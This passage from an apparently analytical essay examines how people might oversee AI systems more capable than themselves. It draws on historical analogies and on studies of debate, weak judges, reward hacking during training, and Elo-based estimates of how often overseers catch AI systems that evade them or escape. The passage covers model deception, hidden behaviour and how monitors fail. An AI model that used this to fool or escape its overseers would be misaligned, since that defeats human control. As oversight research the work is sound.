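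Hanson is probably right when somebody can punish the agent, and Armstrong is probably right when nobody can. Another commenter pointed out that the danger may come from an exceptional agent rather than the average one. If 100 powerful AI systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of turning on their owners, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent.

### Advantages on both sides

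Truman had Marshall and Bradley to help him judge MacArthur, and a medical board can ask one surgeon about another. No government could hire a person who matched an AI system far more capable than any human. This seems to be the most serious difference from the historical cases, because most of the mechanisms that worked despite a wide capability gap relied on other experts.

Human experts also have careers, bodies and colleagues, which give them something to lose. A doctor who loses her licence loses her income and standing, and central bankers want the respect of other economists. An AI model has no income or professional standing, so punishment may mean nothing to it unless training has given it something it wants to keep. But this matters less while people can act without the model's consent. For now, a company can return to an earlier model more easily than Lincoln could find a better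 general, although Rost says that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person.

Copying is a bigger problem. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) notes that fences can contain people but are less reliable against software. Unlike a disloyal general, who commands one army, a flawed model may be running in thousands of places with the same flaw in each. A model's speed also makes oversight harder. At one minute per message, a person working 40 hours a week would need about seven months to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged.

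Some of the differences favour the overseer. A developer can put a model through the same crisis a thousand times and erase its memory after each attempt, which no president could do with a general. A thousand runs without a failure would be good evidence that the model fails less than 0.3 percent of the time in situations like the test. The evidence is weaker if the model can recognise that it is being tested, and it is of little use for predicting behaviour in situations nobody thought to include.

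Researchers can also look inside a model, whereas Turanshah had to guess what his father's soldiers were thinking. According to Rost, current methods can identify individual features in large models but do not explain the models' decisions. That could help if one of the features reliably accompanied deception. A developer can also retrain a model that behaves badly, although training may only teach it to hide the behaviour. All these advantages belong first to the company that owns the model.

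People have long experience of overseeing organisations that outperform any individual. AI Impacts describes several old experiments in which groups beat individuals at puzzles, partly because members caught one another's mistakes. Hospitals and aircraft makers do things that none of their employees could do alone, and governments regulate them with some success. But for each part of the 737 MAX, Boeing had an engineer who understood it and could have explained it to the FAA. An AI system might make decisions that nobody at the company that built it could explain.

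### Counting the failures and the survivors

A list of conquests cannot show how often the stronger side wins, because it leaves out the expeditions that failed. People who worry about AI often point to Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each began with a few hundred Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. They seldom mention Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched inland from the coast of Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of those men reached Mexico, eight years later.

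Studying successful institutions has the opposite fault to studying coups, because it leaves out the failures. Central banks and medical councils survive partly because they worked well enough for governments to keep them. Suppose 100 rulers handed their armies to abler commanders and ten of the commanders seized power. Someone who studied only the coups would find ten failures, someone who studied only the surviving dynasties would find 90 successes, and neither would learn that one in ten commanders seized power.

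The remedy is to count every case of a defined kind, as Powell and Thyne did with 457 coup attempts and Devereaux did with about 85 Roman dictatorships. But even a complete count covers only humans, so history offers plenty of evidence about large differences in knowledge and power but almost none about large differences in intelligence. Cortés had steel, horses and local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents, but he was not cleverer than the Aztecs in the way that an AI system might be cleverer than everyone.

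### Lending the overseer some expertise

The main reply to Rost is that people do not have to judge a more capable AI system alone. In *scalable oversight*, people supervise AI more capable than themselves, often with help from other AI systems. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, *debate*, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The second system serves as the equally capable expert whom no government could hire. Irving hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

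*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people divided among several methods. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief about their subject. Those in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

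Debate clearly helped these judges, but 57.6 percent is still poor when guessing would have been right half the time. The groups also started from different levels. Each had fewer than a hundred people, and the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Pooling the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave the best result, 65.3 percent.

Debate was less reliable when the judge was a weaker AI model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This matters because people could read only a small sample of the debates needed to train or monitor an AI system.

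Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges true beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss their answers in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent but did not help the panels of identical copies. The mixed panels included some stronger models, so variety may not explain all of the difference, but the result supports Törnberg's advice to choose reviewers from different families of models.

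### Success as the gap widens

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the capability gap for five pairs of AI models. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition the judge heard only the solver's defence of its answer, and in the other it also heard a critic. The results are in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

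| Solver and judge | Solver's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |

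The critic helped a great deal in the two pairs with the widest gaps. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could check a specific objection to a solution it had not produced. The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Lincoln used McClellan's subordinates in much the same way. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both tasks have answers that are fairly easy to verify.

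A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, which would reduce the work this kind of oversight takes. Some weak judges may do better without a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3 percentage points on average and lowered that of stronger judges by about three points. The result comes from one pair of advisers, and a weak judge would be badly misled if both made the same mistake.

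Debate may also help during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model to decide which answers to reward. Without a critic, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic raised its peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy then held steady. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

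The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. But in early trials the critic won nearly every argument by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which kept it from explaining some points properly. The model learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes sooner, though another round of debate made up for this. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so the gap in ability between it and the model was fairly small.

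Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated success for wider gaps with the Elo ratings that chess players use. The chance that an overseer beats an AI system trying to evade it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_O)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ is the evading system's rating at the game and $E_O$ is the overseer's. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent.

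They had AI models of different strengths play four games against one another, then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. In one game, five villagers tried to identify a hidden killer. In the others, the overseer judged a debate, searched a program for a concealed flaw, or tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. When the evading system was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

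| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get half of the debates right, so oversight is close to useless even at the best of these figures. The estimates already account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

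A chain of overseers can help, but only if every step succeeds. If the game favours neither side, an overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers the chance to 6 percent, because each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time and both must succeed. If the rules give each overseer a 400-point advantage, the same split raises the chance from 50 to 58 percent, because each step then succeeds 76 percent of the time. This is a reason to look for tasks on which the overseer starts with an advantage, such as checking an answer that was hard to find.

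The percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on the fitted lines and come from models that were instructed to play villains. Stronger models were not much better at deceiving a debate judge or at escaping, but stronger overseers did perform better.

Researchers can score a judge only when they know the right answer, so every question in these experiments was one that somebody could answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) came closer to the open-ended work that developers want AI systems to do. It gave leading AI models pairs of research designs that were identical except for one planted flaw, and asked them to compare the two. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on which design came first. They also favoured specific, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw. A real overseer would have a harder job, because there would be no sound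 version to compare against.
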